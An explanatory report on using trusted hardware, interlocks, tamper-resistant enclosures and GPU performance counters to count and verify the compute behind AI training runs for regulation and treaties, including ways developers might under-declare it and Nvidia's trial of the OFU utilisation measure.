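# Counting the operations behind an AI model's output with trusted hardware, and the limits of the count

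## What is to be counted, and why hardware would do the counting

Training an AI model takes an enormous amount of arithmetic, known as training compute. Regulators and treaty drafters would like to cap that amount, or at least know it, but at present they mostly learn it from the company that trained the model. One proposal is to put a small trusted device on every AI chip. The device would log the arithmetic its chip performs, add the logged arithmetic of every other chip whose data reached it, and sign the total. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) sketches the most detailed published design, as one use of a broader security system called flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (flexHEG). Nobody is known to have built a complete version, so most of what follows concerns a design on paper.

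### The unit, and a rule of thumb

The unit is the floating-point operation, or FLOP, which is a single addition, multiplication or similar step on numbers in floating-point format, a computer's version of scientific notation. FLOPs measure the amount of work done, like miles driven. Chip vendors usually advertise speed, which is measured in FLOP per second.

Nearly all the arithmetic in a language model is matrix multiplication, so that is the operation to count. Multiplying an m by k matrix by a k by n matrix gives m × n entries, each the sum of k products. Each entry takes k multiplications and, if the chip starts from zero and adds every product, k additions, so the whole multiplication takes 2mnk operations. Multiplying a 2 by 3 matrix by a 3 by 2 matrix therefore takes 24 operations. Starting each sum from its first product instead of zero would reduce this to 20, but the difference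 is negligible at realistic sizes. Multiplying two square matrices with 4,096 rows each takes about 137 billion floating-point operations (FLOPs).

A language model is, for the most part, a stack of such matrices. The numbers in them are the model's parameters, and training consists of adjusting those numbers while the model processes text in small pieces called tokens. Running one token forward through the model uses each parameter in one multiplication and one addition, so a model with N parameters needs about 2N FLOPs per token. Training then adds a backward pass, which works out how each parameter ought to change. Every matrix multiplication in the forward pass has two counterparts of the same size in the backward pass: one computes the correction for the parameters themselves, the other carries the error signal down to the layer below. That adds 4N. The total is 6N per token, and over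 D tokens of training text:

training compute ≈ 6 × N × D

The largest version of Meta's Llama 3 has 405 billion parameters and is dense, meaning every token passes through all of them. With a round 15 trillion training tokens, the rule gives 6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³), or about 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOPs.

The rule is rough. It leaves out the work of comparing tokens with one another, which grows with the length of the text. It also counts the operations the mathematics requires (model operations) rather than those the chips execute (hardware operations), so a program that recomputes some intermediate results to save memory executes more than 6ND. N should include only the parameters used for each token. DeepSeek V3, a Chinese model, has 671 billion parameters but routes each token through only 37 billion, so an outsider who used the total would overstate its compute by a factor of 18.

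### One run, thousands of chips

This work runs on accelerators, which are processors built for bulk arithmetic, such as Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs. Suppose, for illustration, that one Nvidia H100 sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second on training. It would need about 2,900 years for the Llama-sized example. The 16,000 H100s that Meta used would take about 66 days at the same rate.

Getting thousands of chips to work on one model is largely a problem of moving data. Each accelerator has its own high-bandwidth memory, which holds its portion of the model and the numbers currently in use. Fast links connect it to its neighbours. In Nvidia's NVL72 design, for instance, 72 accelerators share a rack (or a pair of racks), and nine switches connect each of them to all the others. Network cards and optical cables connect the racks to one another, while a separate network handles internet traffic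 and access to stored files. Data moves more slowly with each step away from the chip. For an H100, Petrie and Aarne give roughly 3 terabytes per second to memory, 900 gigabytes per second over the fast links and 128 gigabytes per second towards the wider network.

Engineers divide the work to suit those speeds. They can split one matrix across several chips, which usually have to be joined by fast links because they constantly exchange partial results. They can also assign successive layers of the model to successive groups of chips. And they can make many copies of this whole setup, feed each copy different text, and average the parameter changes they compute. Large runs commonly combine these methods. The averaging matters most for counting, because after one round the parameters on every copy depend on work done by all the others.

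The set of chips can change during a training run, because operators typically replace a faulty machine and resume from a checkpoint, a saved copy of the parameters. Meta recorded 466 interruptions in 54 days of training and attributed 78% of the unexpected ones to hardware issues.

Within any one accelerator, all of this amounts to ordinary matrix multiplications, with data arriving and leaving. The arithmetic doesn't reveal that it is part of a much larger computation. Each chip's share is also modest, since 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOPs divided among 16,000 chips is about 2.3 × 10²¹ per chip. A counter on a single chip, however accurate, therefore can't measure the size of the whole run.

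### Why anyone wants the total

Training compute serves as a stand-in for capability. More of it has generally gone with more capable models, and a rule about operations is much easier to write than a rule about what a model can do. Petrie and Aarne point to the EU's AI Act and to the American export-control framework of January 2025 as regulation that already relies on it. (What exactly a law includes in training compute varies, and matters a good deal for what a count can prove.)

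Treaty proposals rely on it even more heavily. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a taxonomy of ways to verify international AI agreements, treats a compute threshold as the level past which a violation becomes possible. The threshold can be stated as total FLOPs or as FLOP per second. An inspector can check a limit on FLOP per second mostly by counting the chips in one place, but needs a record of the chips' use over time to check a limit on total FLOPs.

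*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets limits on the total operations in a training run. This draft agreement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute would prohibit runs above 10²⁴ FLOPs and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. Smaller runs would need neither. The ceiling is low by current standards. Estimates cited in the paper put DeepSeek-R1 at about 4 × 10²⁴ and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B at about 5 × 10²⁴. The Llama-sized example would use 36 times the ceiling, but each of its 16,000 chips would perform less than a quarter of the operations at which monitoring begins, so applying the same thresholds to each chip separately would miss the run.

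Scher and colleagues admit that nobody knows how much compute makes a model dangerous, and that better algorithms and data let the same amount of compute produce a more capable model over time. Those are good reasons to debate where to set a threshold, or whether to have one. But any threshold requires somebody to measure compute, and current measurements are poor. When Scher and colleagues charted the compute behind notable models, they could make confident estimates for only some because public data was lacking. Where a developer publishes N and D, anyone can multiply them to estimate training compute, but the figures come from the developer and cover only the training it chose to describe.

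### Two false declarations

Besides N and D, a regulator could require developers to declare how many accelerators they own and what those accelerators did each month, then check that all the figures are consistent. Petrie and Aarne describe two ways this check could fail if a developer lies.

In the first, a company with its own data centre uses the entire facility for one training run, but declares that 80% of its compute goes to inference (running finished models for users) and 20% to training. If the facility performs 10²⁶ FLOPs over the period, the company has declared only 2 × 10²⁵ of them as training. Counting chips would not reveal the false declaration, because the declared total matches the hardware.

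There is a decent answer to this one, at least where the run needs its chips tightly networked. Inference can usually proceed in small groups of chips that have no need of each other, while a training run on this scale has to exchange data across the whole facility. A cloud provider that rents out the machines could notice that the supposed inference chips are trading data with the training chips, and so could trusted hardware that reports network connections. (A company that owns its data centre has no cloud provider looking on, of course.)

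The second case is harder. Here the developer admits to training but declares the successive stages of a single run as unrelated runs. Five runs of 9 × 10²³ FLOPs each would all fall below the 10²⁴ ceiling. If each started from the previous run's final parameters, the final model would have taken 4.5 × 10²⁴ FLOPs to train, about as much as DeepSeek-R1. A map of network connections would show nothing suspicious on any day, because the link between the runs is a saved file and the map doesn't record where files come from.

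### Following the data

A count that travels with the data would expose the second case. Petrie and Aarne propose to tally every operation that could have influenced a given output through any chain of local computation and messages, wherever and whenever the work took place. These operations can be called the output's causal past. If chip A performs 2,000 FLOPs and sends the result to chip B, which performs 1,000 more, then the causal past of B's result contains 3,000 FLOPs. A third chip that ran all week but sent nothing to either of them contributes zero. Under this definition, the five "unrelated" runs count as one, provided that the count stays attached to the saved parameters.

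The total includes every operation that could have contributed to the output. If B received A's result and then ignored it, A's 2,000 FLOPs would still be counted, because the device has no practical way to detect this. The count therefore tends to be too high, which is tolerable for a developer trying to show that it stayed under a limit but less helpful to anyone who wants the exact figure.

Two more terms come from *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025). The prover is the party that uses the chips and makes a claim about them, such as "this model took fewer than X FLOPs". The verifier is the party that checks the claim, and might be a regulator or a rival government. The possibility that it is a rival government explains most of the effort that goes into the hardware.

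Simpler arrangements may be enough between a company and its own government. A cloud provider can vouch for its customers, or an auditor can read detailed logs. Rival states may not agree on any company or inspectorate to trust with that much access to their AI programmes, and full logs would reveal the methods that developers most want to protect. Existing processors can sign a record of which programs they loaded. Petrie and Aarne think this software approach would be relatively quick to deploy, but probably not secure against a sophisticated actor who has the machines in its own building. A dedicated device inside a tamper-resistant casing would inspect the workload on site and release only the conclusion, not the exact count or the code. Frontier training needs thousands of specialised chips from a concentrated supply chain, so there is a realistic place to attach the devices.

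Petrie and colleagues concede that on-site inspections, whistleblower rewards and ordinary intelligence work might make the hardware unnecessary if the main states trusted one another enough. They also expect that some accelerators will always escape the system. The treaty draft by Scher and colleagues would begin with inspectors who have continuous physical access to the chips, and would develop on-chip mechanisms at the same time.

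### Where the design came from

By 2020, people were making modest suggestions for how hardware could back up claims about AI development. One was to give AI accelerators the isolated, protected execution areas that ordinary processors already had. Another was for a laboratory to account in great detail for the computing behind a single project, as a trial, since the field had no standard way of reporting it. Number formats alone made comparison awkward, because an 8-bit operation and a 64-bit operation each count as one but make very different demands on the hardware. With better figures, an auditor might notice that a company owned more computing power than its declared project had used.

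The flexHEG proposal dates from August 2024. A short memo, *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* (2024), listed a limit on the total FLOPs of a training run first among its uses. The memo described a secure processor that instructions would have to pass through before reaching the accelerator. Performance counters (registers that count events on the chip) would provide further evidence, and the chip would be permanently disabled if tampering were detected. The hope was to have compelling prototypes by the end of 2025.

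*Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024), an interim report that followed the same month, proposed an early form of the count. Each processor would attach a "receipt" to every intermediate result, recording how much computation had gone into it. Someone could then trace the receipts back to the random numbers from which training starts and add them up. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues noted that operations performed elsewhere could go uncounted if their results were hidden in what looked like training data. They thought that keeping records of the data for later inspection could probably close this gap.

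ARIA, the British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, commissioned the full report, which came out in three parts in April 2025. The first part gives an overview, the second contains the counting scheme, and the third deals with international agreements. David "davidad" Dalrymple originally proposed a more ambitious device that would enforce an agreed set of rules entirely by itself, so that no authority would ever need to know where a chip was or who owned it. Dalrymple and his co-authors on the first part concluded that this was probably out of reach for early versions, and they widened the idea to include devices that only verify. FLOP counting suits such devices because it requires neither the power to enforce rules nor a technical definition of a safe model.

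The count itself had changed too. Simply adding up receipts can include the same work twice, so the 2025 scheme keeps a separate entry for each source of computation. It has four parts:

1. A trusted component on each accelerator, with a small auditable processor (the guarantee processor) and a casing that reveals tampering or disables the device.
2. A local count of the operations that this one accelerator has performed since it was powered on.
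3. A merge rule for combining the logs that arrive with data from other accelerators.
4. A rule for outside data, which arrives without any log and may hide the results of uncounted work.

Petrie and Aarne wanted flexHEG hardware in large-scale use by 2027. They estimated that a project costing $10 million to $100 million could produce a working version, which could be deployed in two to four years if it fitted easily into existing machines. They worked out some of the four parts in much more detail than others. They give a step-by-step procedure for the merge rule and estimate the storage it needs. But they assume that the trusted component can keep a local count, and only mention performance counters, inspection of the chip's programs and power use as possible ways to get it. Any error in the local count carries over into the signed total.

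## The trusted component and its place on the data path

A verifier who receives a signed operation count can at least establish which device signed it. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) describe the usual method in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*. The device creates a matching public and private key. The verifier receives the public key before any measuring starts, and the device keeps the private key inside itself and uses it to sign each measurement. Anyone with the public key can then confirm that the signature is genuine and that nobody has altered the count since it was signed. A device's signed statement about its own state or activity is called an attestation.

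A signed count would still look genuine if the chip's owner had copied the private key, replaced the counting program, or supplied false readings. The owner has the machine in its own building for years and may have a strong motive to tamper with it. Petrie and Aarne therefore combine a guarantee processor, which keeps and signs the count, with a secure enclosure that keeps the owner's tools away from the processor. In their more robust design, the processor is also part of an interlock, a component on the path data takes into and out of the accelerator.

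### A processor that both sides can check

The guarantee processor has to satisfy both the verifier, who suspects the owner of tampering with the count, and the owner, who suspects that somebody has built in a way to spy on the owner's work or shut it down. The owner's suspicion has a precedent in the Clipper chip, an encryption device that the US National Security Agency developed in the 1990s with a built-in way for government agencies to access people's voice messages. The chip never came into wide use, according to O'Gara and colleagues.

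Much of the argument for a separate processor is that outsiders could audit it. An accelerator is too complicated for them to audit fully, and its maker would not want to publish the design. A small processor that only counts, checks and signs could have a public design. Inspectors could pick finished chips at random, scan them and compare the circuits with the published plans. Petrie and Aarne also suggest fitting guarantee processors from three manufacturers, which would run the same program and use the majority result if their results differed. A backdoor in one of them would then not be enough to falsify a count, though it might be enough to sabotage the accelerator.

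The device's firmware, the low-level program it runs, needs protection as well as its circuits. With secure boot, the device checks signatures every time it starts and loads only firmware signed by the right parties. Rollback protection stops the owner from reinstalling an old version with a known flaw. On consumer devices, the manufacturer alone typically signs updates. For an international agreement, the device could require signatures from a minimum number of the parties, because whoever can change the firmware can change what it counts. The attestation would also have to identify the firmware version, so that the verifier knows which rules produced the count.

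The processor also needs a clock that the owner can't reset. An operation count has no date, and without a trustworthy date an owner could present a genuine certificate from a quiet month as evidence about a busy one.

The processor doesn't need much computing power of its own. Petrie and Aarne would like it to match one of the 192 identical blocks that do the calculations in Nvidia's Blackwell accelerator. That would let it redo small random samples of the accelerator's work and compare the answers.

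### The casing

A tamper-evident enclosure shows an inspector that somebody has opened it. A tamper-responsive enclosure has sensors that detect an attempt to open it and trigger a response, such as wiping the private key or destroying the accelerator with a voltage surge.

Petrie and Aarne argue that tamper evidence is enough for verifying past use, since the verifier only has to know which devices to stop trusting. Commitments about future use need stronger protection, because an owner who has openly abandoned an agreement won't care about a broken seal. Even for a count of past operations, though, a tampered device can keep signing until someone inspects it, so every certificate issued since the last inspection is provisional. If it works, an enclosure that wipes the key when tampered with prevents the device from signing after that point.

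One way to detect a breach is to embed a fine mesh of conductors in the walls and keep measuring its electrical properties. Cutting or drilling changes the readings, and the sensors can react within milliseconds, but they need a battery to keep working if the owner unplugs the machine. Another way is to derive the private key from the electrical properties of the wall, a technique called a physically unclonable function. A damaged wall then yields the wrong key, even if the damage happened with the power off. Deriving the key can take seconds, which is too slow to stop some attacks on a running device, so a designer might well use both methods.

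Enclosures of this type have protected small security processors for decades. The American FIPS 140 standard grades them, and in April 2025 Petrie and Aarne counted four devices on sale with its highest rating, from IBM and a company called Private Machines. Nobody had publicly broken any of the four, although researchers had broken an older IBM model. Petrie and Aarne still think a national government could probably defeat the best enclosures available, but they couldn't estimate the cost per device. That cost matters because an attack that is very expensive each time is a much smaller problem than one that a technician can easily repeat.

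AI accelerators are also harder to enclose than the devices these techniques were developed for. O'Gara and colleagues point out that much of the research concerns smart cards and other low-power chips, whereas an Nvidia B200 gives off up to 1,200 watts of heat. Air or liquid has to carry that heat out of the enclosure without giving an attacker a way in. One proposal is to circulate liquid in a closed loop inside the enclosure and pass only the heat through the wall.

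Ideally nobody would open an enclosure after it is installed, but accelerators in large clusters often fail and need repairs. A casing around a whole rack is quicker to develop than one that fits closely around each chip, but it contains more parts that can fail and exposes more chips if somebody gets in. Manufacturers could include spare accelerators and leave the failed ones in place. This would work better in racks like Nvidia's NVL72, where every chip connects to central switches, than in Google's TPU grids, where one failed chip disrupts the routes between others.

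### On the data path

A guarantee processor in a spare slot on the board would depend on readings that other components relay to it, and the owner might forge those readings. The interlock avoids some of this dependence because all data and instructions entering or leaving the accelerator must pass through it. The owner can't simply route them around it.

Because the interlock sits on the data path, it can attach a record of past operations (the FLOP log) to everything the accelerator sends out and read the logs on everything that comes in. It can also record incoming instructions. Its design depends little on the accelerator's internal design, which would make it easier to adapt to a new chip.

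The multiplications happen inside the accelerator, where an interlock cannot observe them directly. The local count must come from some other measurement, so it can be wrong even when an interlock makes the transfer of counts between chips reliable.

Petrie and Aarne consider several places for the trusted component. The closest to the arithmetic is the accelerator die, the silicon that performs it. A circuit there could read the chip's internal state directly, and an attacker would probably need advanced equipment, such as a focused ion beam, to interfere with signals inside the die. Nvidia reportedly already puts 10 to 40 small control processors on each GPU, including one with access to the whole chip and its memory controllers. Reprogramming these might be fast, but Nvidia would have to cooperate, and the verifier would have to trust a design that Nvidia keeps secret. Petrie and Aarne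 roughly estimate that adding a new, open circuit to all the leading accelerators would take one to four years, not counting the time to replace chips already in use.

The accelerator's high-bandwidth memory is another candidate. A processor inside the memory could take snapshots and recalculate a sample of the results. The verifier would then have to infer the accelerator's operations from its memory reads and writes. Memory chips in 2025 had little or no programmable logic. Major manufacturers such as Samsung were trying to add some, but Petrie and Aarne give no date.

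Petrie and Aarne's plan for a device within two to four years centres on the network interface controller, the card that connects an accelerator to the wider network. Modern cards already contain programmable processors and encryption hardware, and can handle 800 gigabits (100 gigabytes) per second. Data-centre companies can replace them without redesigning the accelerator. Amazon was putting its own cards into NVL72 systems, and already uses such cards to isolate its cloud customers from one another.

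The card's weakness is that it is separate from the accelerator, which does the arithmetic. It handles network traffic directly, but to check anything else it has to read the accelerator's memory over PCIe, the standard connection between components in a server. The data it reads may pass through several other components, and a sophisticated owner might be able to forge it. Nvidia's existing security mode for its GPUs also blocks other companies' devices from reading the memory this way, so Nvidia would have to change that mode.

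The board's management module would be the easiest to replace. It monitors the server, has access to power readings and has little effect on training speed. But the main flow of data doesn't pass through it, so it can't act as an interlock, and its readings would be easier for an attacker to fake.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) compares these approaches from an engineer's point of view and suggests using different ones for different purposes. Existing counters on the chip would be the cheapest option and might be enough for domestic regulation, where cloud providers cooperate. International verification would need the enclosed guarantee processor. Ansari's reservations about that design are that it has a single point of failure and that nobody has published how much performance a chip would lose if all its traffic passed through the processor.

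### Which chips share a count

The trusted component's location also determines which operations a single entry in the count can cover. In an NVL72 rack, the 72 accelerators exchange data over fast links called NVLink, which bypass the network cards. Suppose accelerator A receives partial results from accelerator B over such a link, then sends its output to another rack. An interlock on A's network card can attach A's operations to the output, but it has no record of B's contribution, so the total would be too low even if A's own count were accurate.

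The remedy is to put all the linked accelerators in one enclosure and treat them as one source, with a single count for all their operations. This count is safe for a verifier but coarse. If a job uses eight of the 72 accelerators while the other 64 serve customers at the same rate, the count attached to the job's output will be nine times the true number. A developer could avoid this by running one job at a time on each rack, with some loss of flexibility. Interlocks on the NVLink connections would allow a separate count for each chip, but they would have to handle 900 gigabytes per second, about seven times the traffic on the route to the wider network.

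Every way out of the enclosure must also be monitored, so the separate network that carries saved copies of the model needs an interlock too. Otherwise the parameters would leave without their log, and the count would not carry over to a later training run that might use them. The server's ordinary processor and any storage drives must either sit inside the enclosure or connect through an interlock.

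### Forming an encrypted cluster

An interlock that receives a FLOP log has to know that another interlock sent it, and that nobody changed it on the way. Petrie and Aarne propose to set up encrypted connections before the work begins:

1. The operator declares which devices may send data to which, using a unique ID for each.
2. Each guarantee processor reads this map and lists the devices to which it will send data.
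3. It obtains their public keys, either from a governing body that approves the connections or from a table stored on the device.
4. It generates a random session key and loads it into the encryption hardware on its outgoing path.
5. It encrypts a copy of the session key with each recipient's public key, and sends the copies.
6. Each recipient uses its private key to recover the session key, and can check again that the connection has approval.
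7. The recipient loads the session key into the hardware on its incoming path, ready to decrypt the data.

The procedure uses public-key encryption when devices first connect because it is convenient for that step, but it is far too slow for the data itself. The devices encrypt the data with AES-GCM, a fast standard method that also adds a short tag to each message, calculated from the message and the session key. Anyone who alters the message without knowing the key can't produce a matching tag. Since only approved guarantee processors have the key, a valid tag means that the message came from one of them and that its log is intact.

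Accelerators often send the same data to many others, so each sender uses one session key for all its recipients. Authenticating a message with that key doesn't quite prove which device sent it, because an attacker who compromises a recipient could use the key to forge messages in the sender's name. To limit the damage, the sender could occasionally use its private key, which no other device has, to sign a digest of what it has sent.

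The public keys need a trustworthy source too. If one government supplied the whole table of keys, it could slip in the key of a device that isn't a genuine interlock. Petrie and Aarne suggest that every party monitoring the devices' manufacture publish its own table so that others can compare them. Network switches that add numbers as they pass through would also have to become trusted devices, because they can't add numbers they can't decrypt.

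Encryption takes work, and Petrie and Aarne make an order-of-magnitude estimate of how much. The scrambling step applies 14 rounds of about four operations each, or roughly 50 operations per byte. The tag takes about half as much again, which brings the total to about 75. They compare this with the H100's peak of 1.98 × 10¹⁵ simple 8-bit operations per second:

| Traffic to encrypt | Gigabytes per second | Operations per second | Share of H100 capacity |
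|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerator to memory | 3,000 | 2.25 × 10¹⁴ | about 11% |
| NVLink to nearby accelerators | 900 | 6.75 × 10¹³ | about 3% |
| PCIe, towards the wider network | 128 | 9.6 × 10¹² | about 0.5% |

(In the last case, the printed calculation repeats the bandwidth for memory by mistake, but 128 gigabytes per second gives the stated result.)

The percentages are a guide to the scale of the task, and dedicated circuits might do it more efficiently. The H100 already has such circuits for PCIe traffic, but O'Gara and colleagues expect that NVLink would need its own. On these figures, the network card is the best location, because encrypting its traffic would take the least capacity. Encrypting all memory traffic would take a ninth of the chip's capacity. For comparison, Petrie and Aarne guess that extra cost becomes a significant burden at about 1–2% in typical cases, 5% where regulation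 requires the hardware, and 20% where it has high-level support.

If the hardware can't keep up, the devices could put genuine tags on a secret random selection of data blocks and false ones on the rest. Checking one block in a hundred would cut the work roughly a hundredfold. The FLOP logs could always get genuine tags, but an attacker would have some chance of replacing the accompanying data, and a correct log attached to the wrong data is of little use. This version also leaves the data readable in transit.

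### How close the hardware is

Petrie and Aarne estimate that accelerators with built-in flexHEG hardware would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace older chips in frontier development, counting from when a manufacturer begins serious work. This includes one to four years to change the designs and another 2.7 to 3.9 years before the previous generation stops being useful. The second range is based on data from the research institute Epoch AI. If work began in October 2026, the new accelerators would displace older chips between mid-2030 and late 2034, well after the target of 2027.

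Ansari cites another estimate, of 18 months to four years for development and four more years for wide deployment. The two estimates are similar, but Aarne contributed to both, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

The engineering effort seems small by comparison. Petrie and Aarne estimate 2 to 10 person-years to adapt existing tamper-evident methods to data centres and 10 to 40 to design an open guarantee processor. Most of the delay comes from manufacturing cycles and the chips already installed, which is why they are especially interested in parts that could be added later. Even then, the large cloud companies have their own networking and encryption hardware, which would be expensive to replace.

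The flexHEG prototype that Petrie and Aarne mention measures an accelerator's power use at high resolution. Those measurements could contribute to a count, but the prototype is far from being an interlock that merges counts across a cluster. In April 2026 Ansari still classed on-chip operation counting as technically plausible but without a working prototype, though this rating relies on published work and could miss a company's private project. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) reach a similar view of devices that intercept data between chips. Some versions could attach to existing machines, but the strongest would need redesigned hardware next to the accelerator.

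### If somebody breaks the device

Trusted execution environments, the protected areas in which today's processors run sensitive programs, are the closest technology in wide use to a guarantee processor. Attackers have broken them, some with physical access and others without opening the machine, and Ansari lists a series of flaws in Intel's version, SGX. As of April 2025, Nvidia did not claim that its equivalent for GPUs could withstand sophisticated physical tampering. A dedicated processor in a good enclosure should be more secure, since its designers can put security ahead of speed, but it would also face more determined attackers.

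An attacker who obtains the private key can sign any number, however far it is from the true count, and the signature will pass every check. The harm also spreads beyond one chip, because other interlocks accept the compromised device's messages as genuine. If that device leaves earlier work out of its log, every count that depends on the log will be too low. O'Gara and colleagues describe a related problem for limits on cluster size, in which a few compromised devices could connect clusters that are supposed to be separate.

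This makes it harder to rely on inspections. Ansari argues for the standard used for nuclear materials, where inspectors aim to make cheating detectable rather than impossible. Suppose inspectors examine 300 devices at random from a cluster of 16,000 and never miss a sign of tampering. If the owner has tampered with 1% of the devices, the inspectors have about a 95% chance of finding at least one of them. If the owner needs to tamper with only ten, the chance falls to about 17%. Repeated inspections would improve the odds, and so would a design that forced an attacker to compromise many devices.

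Petrie and Aarne think the hardware has to make cheating expensive and risky enough that most parties won't attempt it, but doesn't have to be unbreakable. Intelligence agencies and whistleblowers would add to the risk. Baker and colleagues would likewise treat on-chip security features and external monitoring devices as separate layers of a larger system, alongside staff interviews and whistleblower protection. They expect the hardware layers to remain possible to circumvent until much more research has been done, whereas a whistleblower programme needs no new technology.

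## Counting one chip's operations with performance counters

An interlock can carry counts reliably from chip to chip, but each chip's own operations must first be counted. One source for that count is the chip's existing performance counters, which programmers use to find out why their code runs slowly. Petrie and Aarne list FLOP counts among the figures these counters could supply, and Ansari, citing a RAND report, writes that Nvidia's H100 already tracks them.

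Operators normally see less direct figures. Nvidia's *Profiling*, a guide to its monitoring software for data centres, defines "tensor activity" as the fraction of clock cycles in which the chip's tensor pipe was active. The tensor pipe handles matrix multiplication instructions. The software averages its activity over an interval, which is one second by default. A reading of 20% could mean that a fifth of the chip's processing blocks worked the whole time, or that all of them worked for a fifth of the time. The reading measures how busy the chip was, so somebody has to convert it into a number of operations.

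Nvidia also has a developer profiler, which can count the operations in a single kernel (a program that runs on the accelerator, typically one step such as a matrix multiplication). But profiling slows the work down, and Nvidia says the tool inserts its own measurement libraries into the program being profiled. The profiler therefore suits an engineer tuning a program better than a verifier who wants a continuous record.

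### From active cycles to operations

The conversion multiplies five numbers:

FLOPs ≈ active fraction × clock rate × operations per cycle in each block × number of blocks × time

According to *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* (Pedersen, Ahn and colleagues, 2026), an H100 has 132 processing blocks, each of which can perform 4,096 operations per cycle on 16-bit numbers. Its tensor circuits run at up to 1.83 billion cycles per second. Multiplying these three numbers gives about 989 trillion FLOP per second, which matches the peak speed in Nvidia's specification. An H100 that shows 60% tensor activity for an hour has performed about 0.6 × (9.89 × 10¹⁴) × 3,600, or 2.1 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs.

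This assumes that the chip ran at top speed for the whole hour. In practice, its clock speed varies with its temperature and power draw. When Pedersen and colleagues had an H100 multiply large matrices continuously, the clock ranged from about 1.20 to 1.56 billion cycles per second and averaged 1.35 billion. At that average, an hour of 60% activity comes to 1.6 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs, about a quarter less than at top speed.

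The top clock speed is also easy to get wrong. Other circuits on the H100 reach 1.98 billion cycles per second, and using that figure for the tensor circuits would overstate their peak rate of operations by 8%.

The clock rate matters only because the software reports active cycles as a fraction of total cycles. The chip counts both and divides the first by the second. A meter designed for counting could report the running total of active cycles instead, and the calculation would no longer need the clock rate.

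### Nvidia's trial of the method

Pedersen and colleagues, who all work at Nvidia, were looking for wasted GPU time. The usual measure of efficiency is model FLOPs utilisation (MFU), which divides the number of operations a model's mathematics requires by the number the chips could have done at full speed in the same time. Somebody has to write a formula for each type of model, and only about 20% of the workloads on the clusters they reviewed reported an MFU.

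Their alternative, Overall FLOP Utilization (OFU), requires no knowledge of the model:

OFU = tensor activity × (actual clock rate ÷ maximum clock rate)

Multiplying OFU by the chip's peak speed and the running time gives a count of operations. The count leaves out arithmetic done outside the tensor circuits, which should be a small share of a language model's operations. Pedersen and colleagues cite an analysis in which matrix multiplication made up 99.8% of the operations in one layer of a transformer, the standard design for such models.

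Pedersen and colleagues first tested OFU on single matrix multiplications of known size, for which they could calculate the right answer. They tested seven combinations of chip and number format, using the H100 and the newer GB200. For each combination, they ran 500 multiplications of random sizes, each for five minutes. The average error ranged from 0.6 to 3.5 percentage points, and OFU was usually too high because the chips do some extra arithmetic. They then measured the extra arithmetic with the developer profiler and corrected for it. The average error fell to 1.2 points or less, and at least 95% of the results for every combination were within two points.

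These errors are in percentage points of utilisation, so for a chip running at 25% of its peak, an error of two points is 8% of the operation count. Continuous monitoring would also be unable to use the correction, which depends on the profiler.

Sampling the clock caused little error. The monitoring software averages tensor activity over time but only takes snapshots of the clock. Even with snapshots 30 seconds apart, the error over 50 minutes of steady work stayed within about 0.2 points.

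The results from real training jobs are harder to interpret. Pedersen and colleagues compared OFU with the MFU that the training software reported for 608 jobs, which used between 8 and 5,888 H100s each. The overall averages were almost identical, at 25.0% and 25.1%. For individual jobs, though, the two measures differed by 6.2 points on average, and their correlation was only 0.53. (The paper's abstract gives a correlation of 0.78, which excludes 82 jobs where the training software had used a wrong formula.)

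One of those wrong formulas gave an MFU of 54% for a job on 288 chips, while the job's OFU was 26%. The formula treated parts of the model as working on lists of 2,048 numbers, when the model had already compressed them to 512. Correcting it brought the MFU down to 18%. So a developer could declare about three times the true figure without meaning to deceive, and a regulator who compared that figure with a hardware counter would have reason to question it.

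Pedersen and colleagues conclude that large disagreements consistently came from errors in the software's formulas, which holds for the cases they investigated. But in the same 288-chip job, OFU was still well above the corrected MFU, and they don't explain why. Even excluding the 82 faulty jobs, OFU and MFU differed by more than ten points in about a sixth of the rest, which is a lot when average utilisation is 25%. They also don't explain why the two measures differed by 12 points on average in the 48 jobs that ran on 16 chips.

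Agreement was better in the large jobs that a compute limit would mainly concern. At every cluster size of 768 chips or more, the average difference was below five points. In a separate training run on 6,144 GB200s, the two measures agreed to within one point on average over about 30 days of running time.

### What counts as one operation

Even when the activity reading is accurate, the total depends on several choices about what to count, and some of these choices change it by more than the errors in Nvidia's trial.

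Number format has the largest effect. In each cycle, an H100 can perform twice as many operations in 16-bit arithmetic as in TF32, a more precise format, and twice as many again in 8-bit. Tensor activity doesn't distinguish between these formats, so an hour at 60% activity and full clock speed could mean 1.1 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs in TF32, 2.1 × 10¹⁸ in 16-bit or 4.3 × 10¹⁸ in 8-bit arithmetic. The GB200 also supports a 4-bit format that is, in theory, eight times as fast as TF32.

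The run on 6,144 chips normally used a mixture of 4-bit, 8-bit and 16-bit arithmetic, but its engineers sometimes switched to 16-bit alone for debugging. The chips performed roughly the same number of operations per second in both cases, but OFU rose during the 16-bit periods because each 16-bit operation occupies the tensor circuits for longer. A verifier who multiplied OFU by a single peak speed would have wrongly concluded that the chips were performing more operations. Pedersen and colleagues describe OFU as "precision-agnostic", which is useful for finding idle chips but a serious limitation when counting operations.

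Even if the format is known, there has to be a rule for whether a 4-bit operation counts as much as a 16-bit one. Counting them equally is simple and fits the ordinary meaning of FLOP. Weighting them by the number of bits would better reflect the demands on the hardware, but a developer could then halve its official total by moving from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers. Operations in different formats also use different amounts of energy, which matters for estimates based on power.

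Programmers can replace floating-point numbers with small integers in many matrix multiplications, and a count of floating-point operations alone would miss this work. Nvidia's tensor-activity counter combines both kinds of instruction in a single figure. O'Gara and colleagues list the use of integer units and the use of floating-point units as possible things to meter. The simplest convention is to count each integer multiplication in a matrix calculation as a floating-point one.

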